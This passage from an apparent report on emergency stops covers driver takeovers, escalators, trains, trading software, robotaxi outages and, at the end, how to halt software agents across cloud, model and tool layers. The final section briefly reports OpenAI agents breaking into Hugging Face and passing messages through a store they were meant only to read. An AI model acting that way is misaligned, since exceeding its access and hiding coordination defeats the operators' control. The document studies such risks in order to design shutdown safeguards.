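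Warnings shorten takeover time, but the two largest reviews differ on how much. Zhang and colleagues found that a takeover request cut the average by 0.58 seconds. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links an alert to a reduction of 64.7 per cent. But the machine can give a warning only if it has detected the hazard or its own fault, and a manual stop is most valuable when it has detected neither.

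The danger can keep growing after a driver takes the controls. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) analysed recordings of ordinary drivers on real roads, including 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the driver assistance switched off. They measured time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, so a car 20 metres behind another and gaining 5 metres a second has four seconds. In 78.5 per cent of the cases, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the assistance switched off than in the five seconds before. Where the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off.

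Part of this is expected, since a driver who has just begun to brake is still closing on the car in front. The figures show that a test should keep timing until the danger has passed, because one that ends when the driver touches the pedal will overstate how well the driver did. They do not show that the automation would have done better.

### Deciding to use the stop

The fatal escalator accident at Davis station, near Boston, in February 2026 shows that people can take a long time to stop a machine even when the hazard is visible and the button works. Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026) reports that more than a dozen people passed the trapped man and two tried briefly to help, but neither pressed the stop button. The man had no pulse by the time an employee pressed it.

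Accounts differ on whether anyone called the emergency services before staff arrived. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* reports that a passer-by's 911 call, about 18 minutes after the fall, brought the staff. Infobae reports that nobody had called when the employee arrived.

Indifference probably explains some of this, but not all. Perez cites a study of security footage from several countries in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. The two people who pulled at the man tried to help, but they did not press the button that would have freed him from the moving steps. Perhaps they did not know about it, or did not think of it under stress.

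The transit authority's later campaign addressed that gap. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, the person ahead of her pressed the stop button, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). Axios (2026) reported that she went to hospital with only a hand injury. The campaign may not explain the difference from February, because this bystander was within reach of the button, whereas many of the riders in February were on the staircase alongside. Transit authorities could learn more by recording every use of the button, including needless ones, before and after such a campaign.

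Some operators have kept the stop button inconspicuous to prevent needless stops. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority did not publicise its escalator stops, for fear that pranksters would use them and riders would fall. It ordered prominent signs in 1989, only after an escalator had caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Even a trained employee on the premises needs time to stop a machine. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026) describes a person with a pushcart who fell backwards on a moving escalator. The station manager shut it down about 57 seconds later. At half a metre a second, the steps would have moved 28 metres in that time.

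Professionals also often fail to abort, even when their instructions are clear. Airlines require pilots to abandon a landing and climb away (a go-around) if the aircraft is not on the right path and at the right speed by a set height. About 4 per cent of approaches fail to meet these conditions, and crews go around in only about 3 per cent of those, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017).

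These crews have the controls, the training, the authority and a written rule, but usually no visible emergency. Most unstable approaches still end in a safe landing, and each safe landing probably makes the rule look overcautious. Smith, Jameson and Curtis, who wrote *Inspiring the Decision to Go Around* (2013), took part in a research project on the psychology of these decisions. Perez notes that aviation has since turned to automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore.

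The figure needs two qualifications before anyone applies it to autonomous machines. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* notes that go-arounds carry their own risks, so a rate of 100 per cent would not necessarily be safest. The foundation also estimated that a go-around could have prevented 83 per cent of the runway excursions it studied, but Aviation Week's *Checklist* reports that just over half of those excursions followed an approach that was stable until the landing itself. Perfect compliance with the rule on unstable approaches would therefore have prevented fewer than half of them. The supervisor of a robot fleet faces a similar choice between a stop that certainly disrupts the work and a hazard that usually causes no harm. Perez's incident study likewise found 340 cases in which somebody could have used a stop and nobody did.

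### Software that outruns its supervisors

Some systems do damage so quickly that even a prompt decision to stop them comes too late to prevent much of it. On 1 August 2012, a fault in the order-routing software of Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lasted 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still held an old function. The new orders activated it, and it kept buying and selling without registering that it had already filled the customers' orders. While handling 212 small orders, the system made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second.

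Knight's staff could have noticed the fault before the market opened, because an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned an error. But Knight had not designed those messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived. Once trading began, engineers could see that something was badly wrong but did not know which part of the system was responsible. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers misbehave as well.

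A single control that cut the firm off from the market would have let staff stop the trading without first finding the fault. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so using such a control after five minutes might have saved roughly $400 million and limited the loss to about $50 million, though the real losses depended on the price at which Knight later disposed of the shares. An automatic limit would have been far quicker. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The firm bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. At that average pace, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second.

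Financial regulators require both kinds of protection. The SEC's market access rule, already in force in 2012, requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and Knight paid $12 million to settle charges that it had broken the rule. The SEC rule does not mention a kill switch, but the EU's 2017 standards for algorithmic trading (Delegated Regulation 2017/589) require firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue. Firms' monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. Firms must also have controls that automatically disable a trading strategy after a preset number of repeated executions, until a named member of staff turns it back on.

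Under the EU's rules, automatic limits deal with the faults that somebody foresaw, and a person deals with the rest. Knight made an average of about 7,400 trades every five seconds, so an alert and a person could not have stopped the trading in time without automatic limits.

### Automatic triggers

An automatic trigger carries out the first three steps without a person. Chemical plants have relied on such triggers for decades. Their safety controllers, like those the Triton attackers reached, act once a reading such as pressure crosses a threshold.

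If a car travelling at 50 km/h detects a child 15 metres ahead and begins to brake by itself within 0.3 seconds, it still hits her, but at about 23 km/h instead of 50. For presses and similar machines, the standard ISO 13855 uses similar arithmetic to set the distance between a safety sensor and the danger. It assumes that a hand can move at 2 metres a second. If a press takes 0.2 seconds to stop after a hand breaks a light beam in front of it, the beam has to be at least 40 centimetres from the danger, plus an allowance for how far the hand can reach before the beam detects it.

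However, a trigger responds only to what its designers chose to measure. Hill reports in *Woman Falls Down Subway Escalator* that when a woman had a seizure and fell on an escalator at Harvard Square station, the machine jammed on her clothing and stopped itself. But the escalator at Davis station kept moving after it caught a man's shirt.

Designers can make a trigger more sensitive, but it will then cause more false alarms. Suppose 1,000 pavement robots each cover 20 km a day, a real emergency arises every 10,000 km and the trigger fires needlessly every 100 km. The fleet will make two necessary stops a day and 200 needless ones. A needless stop at walking pace is a nuisance, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason may cause a collision. Operators who face frequent false alarms tend to weaken the trigger, as Uber did when it suppressed its test car's hard braking before the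 Tempe crash.

How serious each error is depends on the machine. A press that stops needlessly loses a few seconds of production, so its designer can set it to stop at the slightest sign of danger. A machine that is dangerous to stop suddenly needs stronger evidence first, which takes time to gather. One compromise is to slow down on weak evidence and stop on strong evidence. Another, which Perez suggests is sometimes the safest, is for the machine to stop itself and only then call a person, who has the easier job of deciding whether to restart it.

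### Dead-man controls

A dead-man control stops the machine unless a person keeps holding it or responding to it, so it works even if the operator faints. A worker programming an industrial robot by hand at close range holds a three-position switch. The arm moves only while she keeps the switch in the middle position, and stops if she lets go or clenches her hand in alarm. ISO 10218 also limits the arm to 250 millimetres a second during this work. At that speed it travels about 38 centimetres in 1.5 seconds, compared with 3 metres for an arm moving at 2 metres a second.

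A dead-man control shows only that it is being held. In January 2003 a commuter train derailed at Waterfall, near Sydney, after its driver had a heart attack, and he and six passengers died. The official inquiry found that the weight of his legs could have kept the dead-man pedal pressed down. Railways therefore often add a device that requires the driver to respond at intervals. The UN's lane keeping regulation takes a similar approach with cars. The system treats the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of alertness, such as a blink or a deliberate head movement, in the past 30 seconds. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car begins to stop by itself at least 10 seconds after the request.

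The main difficulty with remote supervision is choosing the interval between confirmations. A supervisor who must confirm each of three robots every 10 seconds will press a button 1,080 times an hour. She will soon do it without looking, and any lapse will stop a robot that was working properly. If the interval is a minute, she has time to look, but a robot moving at 6 km/h may travel 100 metres before it stops if she falls asleep. A dead-man control suits a person whose hand is already on one machine far better than a person watching several on a screen.

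### Speed limits

The remaining option is to slow the machine until a person can keep up. Perez observes that no rule can shorten the time a train needs to brake, but a speed limit or a minimum distance between trains can keep that time adequate. The stopping formula can be turned round to give the highest safe speed:

v = a · (√(t² + 2d/a) − t)

Suppose a supervisor's camera shows 10 metres of clear pavement, and the robot brakes at 7 m/s². If the supervisor and the link together take 2 seconds to respond, the robot can travel at up to 16 km/h and still stop within that distance. If the supervisor has lost track of what the robot is doing and the delay grows to 4 seconds, the limit falls below 9 km/h. A manufacturer that wants a faster robot therefore has good reason to improve the camera, the link and the supervisor's working conditions.

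The software counterpart of a speed limit is a cap on how much a system may do before a person checks its work. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) proposes reducing the speed or scope of a system's decisions to match what its supervisors can follow. Many firms already do something like this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. It also cites evidence that a system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much human review it needs. Two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 points needed people to review 39.2 and 29.6 per cent of their work to reach the same reliability.

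A speed limit produces no false alarms in the usual sense, but it slows every journey, including the great majority in which nothing goes wrong. That makes it the easiest safeguard to weaken. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* predicts that when software can repair a flaw in seconds, firms will see human approval as a bottleneck and remove it. A firm is unlikely to keep a voluntary speed limit if a competitor has none, so a legal requirement has the clearest advantage for this safeguard.

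### Which machines a human stop suits

A regulator could answer much of this question with a trial for each kind of machine. Testers would let ordinary users or supervisors watch the machine run normally for an hour or more, then stage a hazard without warning. They would measure the time from the first visible sign of danger until the machine comes to rest, and compare it with the time before someone would have been hurt. People who never react would count as failures. The regulator should publish the share of people who stopped the machine in time, because an average stopping time can look reassuring even if one person in twenty does nothing.

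If 300 people in a row stop the machine in time, there is 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 successful stops in a row. That would be expensive for a small manufacturer, but the results of one study could apply to every machine with a similar speed, control and setting.

Each trial should compare a manual stop, an automatic trigger, and both together. If the manual stop adds nothing to the trigger, there is no reason for the law to count it as a safeguard, though it may still be worth having for hazards that the trials did not include. Testers should also run the machine for long periods without hazards and count the needless stops, because otherwise an oversensitive trigger would rank as the best design.

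Until such trials exist, any answer based on the arithmetic is provisional. A human stop is a reasonable main safeguard where the machine is slow, the danger is visible and someone stands within reach of the control, as with a pavement robot or an escalator. It is a weak one for cars in traffic, trading software, and fast machines that share one remote supervisor. These need automatic triggers and limits as their main protection, with a human stop as a backup for whatever those miss. The cases between these groups are the hardest to judge. An alert worker next to a warehouse vehicle moving at 10 km/h has enough time to stop it, but a distracted one across the hall does not, and only a trial in a real warehouse would show which of the two is more typical.

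## Whether a stopped machine is a safe one

An emergency stop ends a machine's movement, but it can leave other dangers in place or create new ones. A robot arm that holds a casting with a magnet can drop it when the power fails, but a designer can easily prevent this by putting the magnet on a separate supply. Stopping is harder to make safe when the machine controls heat or pressure, shares a track with other machines, needs power to stay in the air, or supplies something people can't do without.

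### Ordered shutdown in process plants

Suppose a chemical reactor holds 10 tonnes of solvent and the reaction gives off 500 kilowatts of heat. Pumps circulate cooling water and a stirrer keeps the mixture even. A button that cut all the power would stop the pumps and the stirrer but not the reaction. The liquid would start warming at about 1.5 °C a minute. Many reactions roughly double in speed with every 10 °C. If this one did, the liquid would gain 60 °C in less than ten minutes, instead of the 40 it would take at a constant rate, and the pressure might burst the vessel.

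Operators therefore shut such a plant down in stages. They first close off the incoming chemicals and keep the cooling and stirring running, on backup power if necessary. They may add a substance that halts the reaction or send gas to a flare. They turn off the pumps only when the contents are cool. Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown and notes that an abrupt stop can cause the release it was meant to prevent.

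A machine can stay dangerous for days after it stops. When control rods end the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, the fuel at first still gives off about 6 or 7 per cent of the reactor's full heat output, or around 200 megawatts for a reactor that normally produces 3,000. At Fukushima in March 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then knocked out the backup power for cooling, and three cores melted.

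Designers put several layers of protection between a fault and a disaster. The ordinary control system keeps the temperature in range. If it fails, an alarm calls an operator. If the operator doesn't act, separate safety controllers shut the process down in sequence. A relief valve vents excess pressure, and walls or basins contain a spill. If the control system fails once in ten years, the operator misses one alarm in ten, and the safety controllers and the relief valve each fail one time in a hundred, all four would fail together about once in a million years.

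That calculation holds only if the layers fail independently. At Fukushima one tsunami disabled the main cooling and its backup together.

The law also provides for safe shutdown. Under the US workplace safety statute, a court can order people out of a plant that poses an imminent danger, but it may let in the workers needed to shut the process down in a safe and orderly way or to keep it able to resume. Perez cites the EU's Seveso III Directive and Britain's regulations on major accident hazards for the same duty to shut down safely.

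### Holland Park

It may be better for a train to continue to the next station than to stop immediately. On London's Central line, the passenger alarm applies the emergency brake only if part of the train is at a platform. Otherwise the train carries on to the next station, where staff can reach it and people can get out.

On 25 August 2013, smoke from a faulty motor entered a crowded train at Holland Park station. According to the official accident report, RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a London Underground train at Holland Park station* (2014), the train had moved about five metres when a passenger pulled the alarm, so it stopped with its first car partly in the tunnel. The doors stayed locked because London Underground's rules require the driver to investigate before opening them on a train partly in a tunnel, where passengers could step out beside a live rail.

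The driver asked over the intercom what was wrong. Passengers shouted that there was a fire, but he thought they said "fight". After telling the line controller he was going to look, he shut down his cab and walked back through the train. Passengers in the other cars heard nothing from him. About 100 seconds after the train stopped, passengers began climbing out through the gap between two cars, and around 13 people, including children, escaped this way. A staff member opened one set of doors after about three minutes, and the driver opened the rest a minute later.

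There was no fire and nobody reported an injury. But the stop kept frightened people in a place they believed was burning, and their escape was probably more dangerous than the smoke. The stop also affected people who had never seen the smoke. The westbound service stood still for 19 minutes, another train stalled in the tunnel behind, and about 800 people had to leave the station by a long spiral staircase. RAIB's six recommendations dealt mostly with what happens after the alarm, such as cab controls, driver training and line controllers' procedures.

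An operator can install an emergency stop that works and still not prepare its staff for the minutes afterwards. London Underground reviewed the alarm's design and proposed no further action, according to RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status*. In May 2023 passengers again climbed out of a train that had stopped partly in a station, at Clapham Common. According to RAIB's *Uncontrolled evacuation of a partially platformed train at Clapham Common* (2024), one possible factor was that London Underground had not fully applied and retained the lessons of Holland Park.

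### Machines that have to keep flying

Ignoring air resistance, a 4 kg drone that loses power 100 metres up falls for about 4.5 seconds and lands at 44 metres a second with about 3,900 joules of energy, enough to kill someone. Under a parachute that slows it to 5 metres a second, it lands with 50 joules. But the descent takes 20 seconds, and a wind of 5 metres a second would carry it 100 metres sideways in that time, perhaps from an empty field to a road. Hovering until the radio link returns avoids both problems until the battery runs low. The operator therefore has to choose among these responses for each flight, according to what is underneath.

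A twin-engine airliner that loses an engine over the ocean can't stop. Regulators therefore limit how far its planned route may be from an airport it could reach on the other engine.

### Choosing where a driverless car stops

SAE J3016, the industry standard for levels of driving automation, defines a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The software usually has several options for reaching it.

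| Option | When it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane at once | The brakes, steering or main sensors are failing | Another vehicle hits the car from behind |
| Pull over to the kerb or hard shoulder | The car can still change lanes safely | A collision on the way, or with someone at the roadside |
| Drive slowly to an exit or car park | The fault is minor, or only the remote link is down | A second fault on the way |
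| Wait in place for remote staff | Nothing has failed, but the software can't settle what to do | The answer takes too long |

For each option, the designer can add the danger of getting there to the danger of standing there:

risk ≈ (danger per minute driving × minutes of driving) + (danger per minute standing × minutes until help arrives)

Suppose a car with one failed sensor is on an elevated road, where each minute stopped in a live lane carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision and each minute of driving with the fault carries a 1 in 500 chance. Stopping at once and waiting 20 minutes for help gives a risk of about 2 per cent. Driving two minutes to an exit and parking out of the traffic gives about 0.4 per cent. If the brakes were failing and each minute of driving carried a 1 in 20 chance of a collision, the drive would have a risk of about 10 per cent, and the car should stop in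 its lane. But if help took two hours to arrive, the risk of waiting in the lane would be about 11 per cent, and driving to the exit would be slightly safer even with failing brakes.

The software also has to judge correctly what has just happened. The Cruise taxi that dragged a woman in 2023 was pulling over to reach its minimal risk condition.

The standard does not say how safe the final position must be. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith says he has pushed for four years to add a minimum level of safety to the definition, so that a car could not satisfy it by pausing in a live lane where a human driver would not. He would arguably class such a car as level 3, which relies on a person to take over, rather than level 4.

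The wording has since weakened. Drafting papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in the UN's rules for driverless vehicles with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", a change Smith regrets. A minimal risk is the lowest available, whereas a mitigated risk only has to be lower than before. The new term more accurately describes what a stranded car can achieve, but it also requires manufacturers to prove less.

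### When a whole fleet stops

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). But requests for confirmation came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited at junctions with their hazard lights on.

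ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that city officials, using Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Waymo had only a little over 800 cars in the whole Bay Area, according to Jacobs's *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*. If that figure is right, many cars must have stopped more than once, and other accounts are wrong to report more than 1,500 stalled cars.

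At least three of the stopped cars got in the way of emergency services. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

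Suspending Waymo's service did not clear the streets. San Francisco's mayor texted the company's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine at 5:46 p.m., and Waymo paused rides at 6 p.m. More than two hours later, the chief executive told him that all cars were "pulled over or actively headed back to base", according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

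Waiting for confirmation was defensible for any one car, but it caused trouble when hundreds of cars did it at once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, although SFCTA says Waymo declined to disclose the ratio of operators to cars. If 800 cars each needed 30 seconds of an operator's time at the same moment, 70 operators with no other work would take nearly six minutes to reach the last one. That car might then send another request at the next dark junction.

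Like the tsunami at Fukushima, the blackout disabled two protections at once. It darkened the traffic signals that the cars normally rely on and overwhelmed the staff who were supposed to help when the cars couldn't cope. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for such failures. Extra staff would help only if they could still connect to the cars, and a power cut can also take down the mobile network. Smith adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have to free them in a particular order.

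On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis halted in the Chinese city of Wuhan, this time without a blackout. Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). One passenger read on a screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. Some people were trapped for nearly two hours, according to local media cited in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The doors opened, but people were afraid to step out into the traffic.

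Police reported a system malfunction and no injuries. The lack of injuries is weak evidence of safety, because even if each stop were a separate trial, 100 stops without an injury would be compatible with a true injury rate of about 3 in 100. A Chinese commentary, ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stops to a lost connection to Baidu's cloud. It says this triggered the cars' "minimal risk strategy", which stopped them where they were and caused several rear-end collisions. Neither Baidu nor the government has confirmed this. If this account is correct, the designers had chosen a single safe state for a lost connection and applied it on both side streets and ring roads. The commentary adds that the final draft of China's mandatory standard requires the car's own system to choose a reasonable response when the connection is unstable or remote help fails.

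San Francisco had another breakdown on 4 July 2026, when dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after the fireworks. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). A flat battery stops a car without anyone choosing to stop it, and a remote operator can't get it moving again. The mayor then asked the state for tighter rules, KQED reports.

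Waymo tracked the heavy rain that flooded the city on 18 November, reduced its fleet beforehand, and paused the service at about 11 a.m. Even so, The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) lists one car blocking a flooded junction and another disabled elsewhere. This was one storm, and nobody knows how many cars would otherwise have stalled, but withdrawing cars early limits how many can get stuck.

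### Systems that other people depend on

Stopping a machine can be dangerous when people depend on what it provides, even if the stopped machine is itself harmless. If software controlling a hospital's infusion pumps gives a patient too much of an opioid, stopping the pump is the right response. But if the pump is delivering the drug that keeps a patient's blood pressure up, stopping it could kill the patient within minutes. The stop button on the same model of pump would therefore need two different safe states, depending on the drug.

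An emergency stop can also be dangerous on a power grid, where supply has to match demand at every moment. If a program controlling 3,000 megawatts of batteries misbehaves on a grid that is using 30,000, cutting off all the batteries could remove a tenth of the supply at once. It might be safer to hold them at their last steady output while human controllers bring other plants online.

Companies now face a milder version of this problem with AI models. An executive at the security firm Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that losing a model could disrupt the work built around it overnight. Another executive says smaller companies are more exposed because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. Both work for security companies, which stand to gain from such worries, but the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 showed that a widely used model can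 disappear within hours.

ITPro also cites a survey by the software company Kiteworks in which 79 per cent of 459 security and compliance professionals lacked a tested way to shut down a running AI agent. A firm that has never tested a shutdown is unlikely to know what else would stop with the agent.

They advise listing every process that relies on a model, preparing a fallback for the important ones and not depending on a single supplier. Hospitals already do something similar for electricity by keeping backup generators and testing them regularly. For software, the fallback may be staff who still know how to do the job, but this becomes harder to guarantee the longer the software does it for them.

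Restoring the service also takes planning. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting hospitals and airlines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, but people had to repair many of the machines one by one. An operator who has to bring back thousands of machines should decide beforehand which to restart first. After a blackout, grid controllers reconnect customers in blocks, because reconnecting everyone at once could overload the plants that have just restarted.

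### Who defines the safe state, and who may restart

Most laws on stopping machines mention the dangers of a stop only in general terms. The EU AI Act refers to a halt "in a safe state", and the Machinery Regulation bans emergency stops that create additional risks. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act requires proportionality, which points towards the least restrictive measure that will work, such as suspending one account before shutting down a whole model.

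The least restrictive measure is not always the safest. If officials slowed down a hospital's triage software instead of stopping it, nurses might keep waiting for its answers when it would be better to switch to paper. A regulator would have to compare how much harm each measure might cause, as well as how much of the system it leaves running.

The manufacturer usually decides what the safe state is, but it knows the machine better than the places where people will use it. The maker of an infusion pump can't know which drug is in it, and a robotaxi company may not know which street an ambulance is about to use. San Francisco's emergency and fire departments asked Waymo to connect its software to their notices telling people to avoid an area, but the company's representative would not commit to that at the hearing in March 2026. A better rule would have the manufacturer propose a safe state,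 the operator adapt it to the site, and the local emergency services approve it for any fleet on public roads.

The testing rules have a similar gap. *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Cheng, 2026) reports that China's new standard makes companies run simulations, closed-course tests and road trials before they deploy automated driving. Testing a single car this way would not reveal what happens when 800 cars need help at once. Delegates working on the UN rules have at least considered the effect on other road users. In spring 2026 they were still rewording proposed guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, on what counts as an unreasonable disruption of traffic.

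The laws cover restarting in even less detail. Resetting an emergency stop must not restart the machine, so someone has to decide separately to restart it. Perez notes that the AI Act does not specify who may order a suspension, on what evidence, or when the system may return to use. Past stops have ended in very different ways.

| Stop | Who allowed the restart | What had to happen first | What the public learned |
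|---|---|---|---|
| Holland Park train, 2013 | Fire brigade and London Underground | Confirmation that there was no fire, a brief test, and staff on board ready to stop the train | A full report 11 months later |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Federal Aviation Administration | Corrections to each aircraft | The list of corrections |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026 | US government | A filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass | Anthropic's account, but not the order |
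| New robotaxi permits in China, 2026 | Chinese authorities | A safety review of the whole industry | No official cause by late July |

China froze new autonomous driving permits after the Wuhan stoppage. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reports that regulators also told cities to review their robotaxi operations. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reports that China gradually resumed issuing permits after the review ended in late June, and that residents filmed Baidu's cars on Wuhan's streets again, some with safety drivers. Bringing cars back with safety drivers was a sensible intermediate step. But without a published cause, other companies can't check whether their cars have the same fault.

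Waymo resumed service in San Francisco the day after the blackout, two days before it published its explanation. A rule could allow a quick return after an ordinary fault but require more evidence after a stop that blocked emergency services. After such a stop, the company would have to identify the cause or limit the system to a smaller area until it did.

Restarting can also destroy evidence. At Holland Park, a computer log would have shown whether a brake had been dragging, but uncoupling the cars for maintenance erased the log. Before anyone restarts or dismantles a machine, they should copy its records.

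### Testing whether a stop lowers the total risk

A stop helps if the harm it prevents exceeds the harm it causes, including the harm from needless stops. For one kind of machine over a year, the benefit is

B = n·h − (n + f)·s

where *n* is the number of real emergencies that the stop interrupts, *h* the average harm if the machine had carried on, *f* the number of needless stops and *s* the average harm that a stop causes. Suppose a robotaxi fleet has 10 real emergencies a year, each of which would have caused 0.1 serious injuries on average, and 500 needless stops. If each stop causes 0.001 serious injuries, the stops prevent 1 injury and cause 0.51, so they are worth having. If the needless stops cluster on one evening and block ambulances, *s* might rise to 0.003. The stops would then cause 1.53 injuries and do more harm than good, even though each car behaves exactly as before.

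Testers can measure part of *s* by triggering the stop at the worst moments, such as when the reactor is hottest or the robot is holding its heaviest load. They should keep measuring until the machine is back in service or out of everyone's way, because a test that ended when the Holland Park train stopped would have counted as a success.

For fleets, testers could cut the remote link to many cars at once, first in simulation and then on closed roads, send an ambulance through, and publish how long it was delayed. For systems that others depend on, a hospital or utility could switch the software off for a planned hour at a quiet time, with staff ready to step in, and then try longer periods. It should count the tasks that staff missed and time the return to normal. These drills carry some risk, but the hospital or utility can choose when to run them, which it can't do with a real outage.

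Estimating *h* is harder, because nobody sees what a stopped machine would have done if it hadn't stopped. Investigators could use event recorder data to replay the scene in a simulator, with the machine either carrying on or pulling over instead of stopping in its lane, and count how often someone would have been hurt. They would need recordings of the stops that ended harmlessly as well as the accidents, or they would overestimate the danger of both choices.

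Operators would also have to report every stop, including where it happened, how long it lasted, what caused it and whom it blocked. Waymo declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, so nobody outside the company can estimate *s* for the largest robotaxi stoppage so far.

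## Whether a stop works on software agents

A stalled robotaxi is in one place, so somebody can tow it away. A software agent runs on several companies' computers, and much of its work takes effect in other people's systems. Whoever orders a stop has to know which computers to reach, and reach them before the agent sends instructions to those systems.

### Why a program has no single button

A software agent consists mainly of a model, usually a large language model, that writes text and an ordinary program that acts on that text. If the model writes an instruction to send an email, no email goes out until the program, which holds the password to the email account, sends it. Perez points out that a model therefore can't resist shutdown through its output alone. Whatever the model writes, an administrator can stop the program, for example by revoking a password or cutting a connection.

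A software agent can be hard to stop because its parts often belong to different firms, and one part can keep working after another has stopped. Suppose a furniture maker uses an agent to buy timber. The agent's program runs on a server rented from a cloud company and sends its questions to a model that an AI company hosts. The agent misreads a stock list and concludes that the firm has run out of oak. It places an order every five minutes from 9:05 to 10:00, 12 in all, and sets one of them to repeat every Monday on the supplier's website. It also emails 30 customers that their furniture will be late. When the manager notices, just after 10:00, eight more emails are waiting in the program's queue.

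Perez lists six sites at which somebody could halt such an agent.

| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt there stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | AI company | New instructions | The eight queued emails |
| Connections to tools, such as email | Deployer (the furniture maker) | Use of that tool | Work through any other tool the program can reach |
| The program's server | Deployer or cloud company | The program and its queue | A copy of the program started elsewhere |
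| The model's servers | AI company | All answers from those servers | The program, with its queued emails |
| The chips in those servers | Chip maker or regulator | The computing, if the chips have such a control | Everything outside the chips |
| The electricity supply | Utility or data centre | All the equipment on that supply | Equipment elsewhere |

Halting the agent at any site does not undo the 30 emails or the 12 orders. The repeating order is worse, because the supplier's website will place it again next Monday even if the agent no longer exists.

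The sites also differ in how many other people a halt affects. Cutting the agent's access to the ordering account harms nobody else, while shutting down the model's servers cuts off every customer who uses them. The furniture maker's best first move is to cut the tool connections, because the manager controls them and doing so also blocks the queued emails. But if the agent uses the manager's own password, revoking it locks her out of the account she needs to warn suppliers. Perez cites a proposal by Alan Chan and colleagues to give agents separate channels, which a provider could shut down without affecting the ones people use.

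Nobody can yet rely on chips as an off switch. Export controls govern who may buy advanced chips, not whether installed chips keep running. Some researchers propose chips that work only while they hold a valid licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. This would be a dead-man control for a data centre. Perez notes that its value would depend on who decides on renewals and on what evidence. Cutting the electricity is an even blunter method and often a slow one, because data centres have backup batteries and generators.

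When agents work as a group, a stop can also target the channel they use to communicate. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had exchanged messages through a shared store of software components that they were supposed to read but not alter. Closing that store could have cut the agents off from one another without halting any of them.

The number of firms involved also depends on how the deployer obtained the model. If the furniture maker had downloaded a model and run it on its own computer, it could halt the first four sites by itself. The model's developer could halt none of them, because a developer cannot switch off copies of a model that it has published for download.

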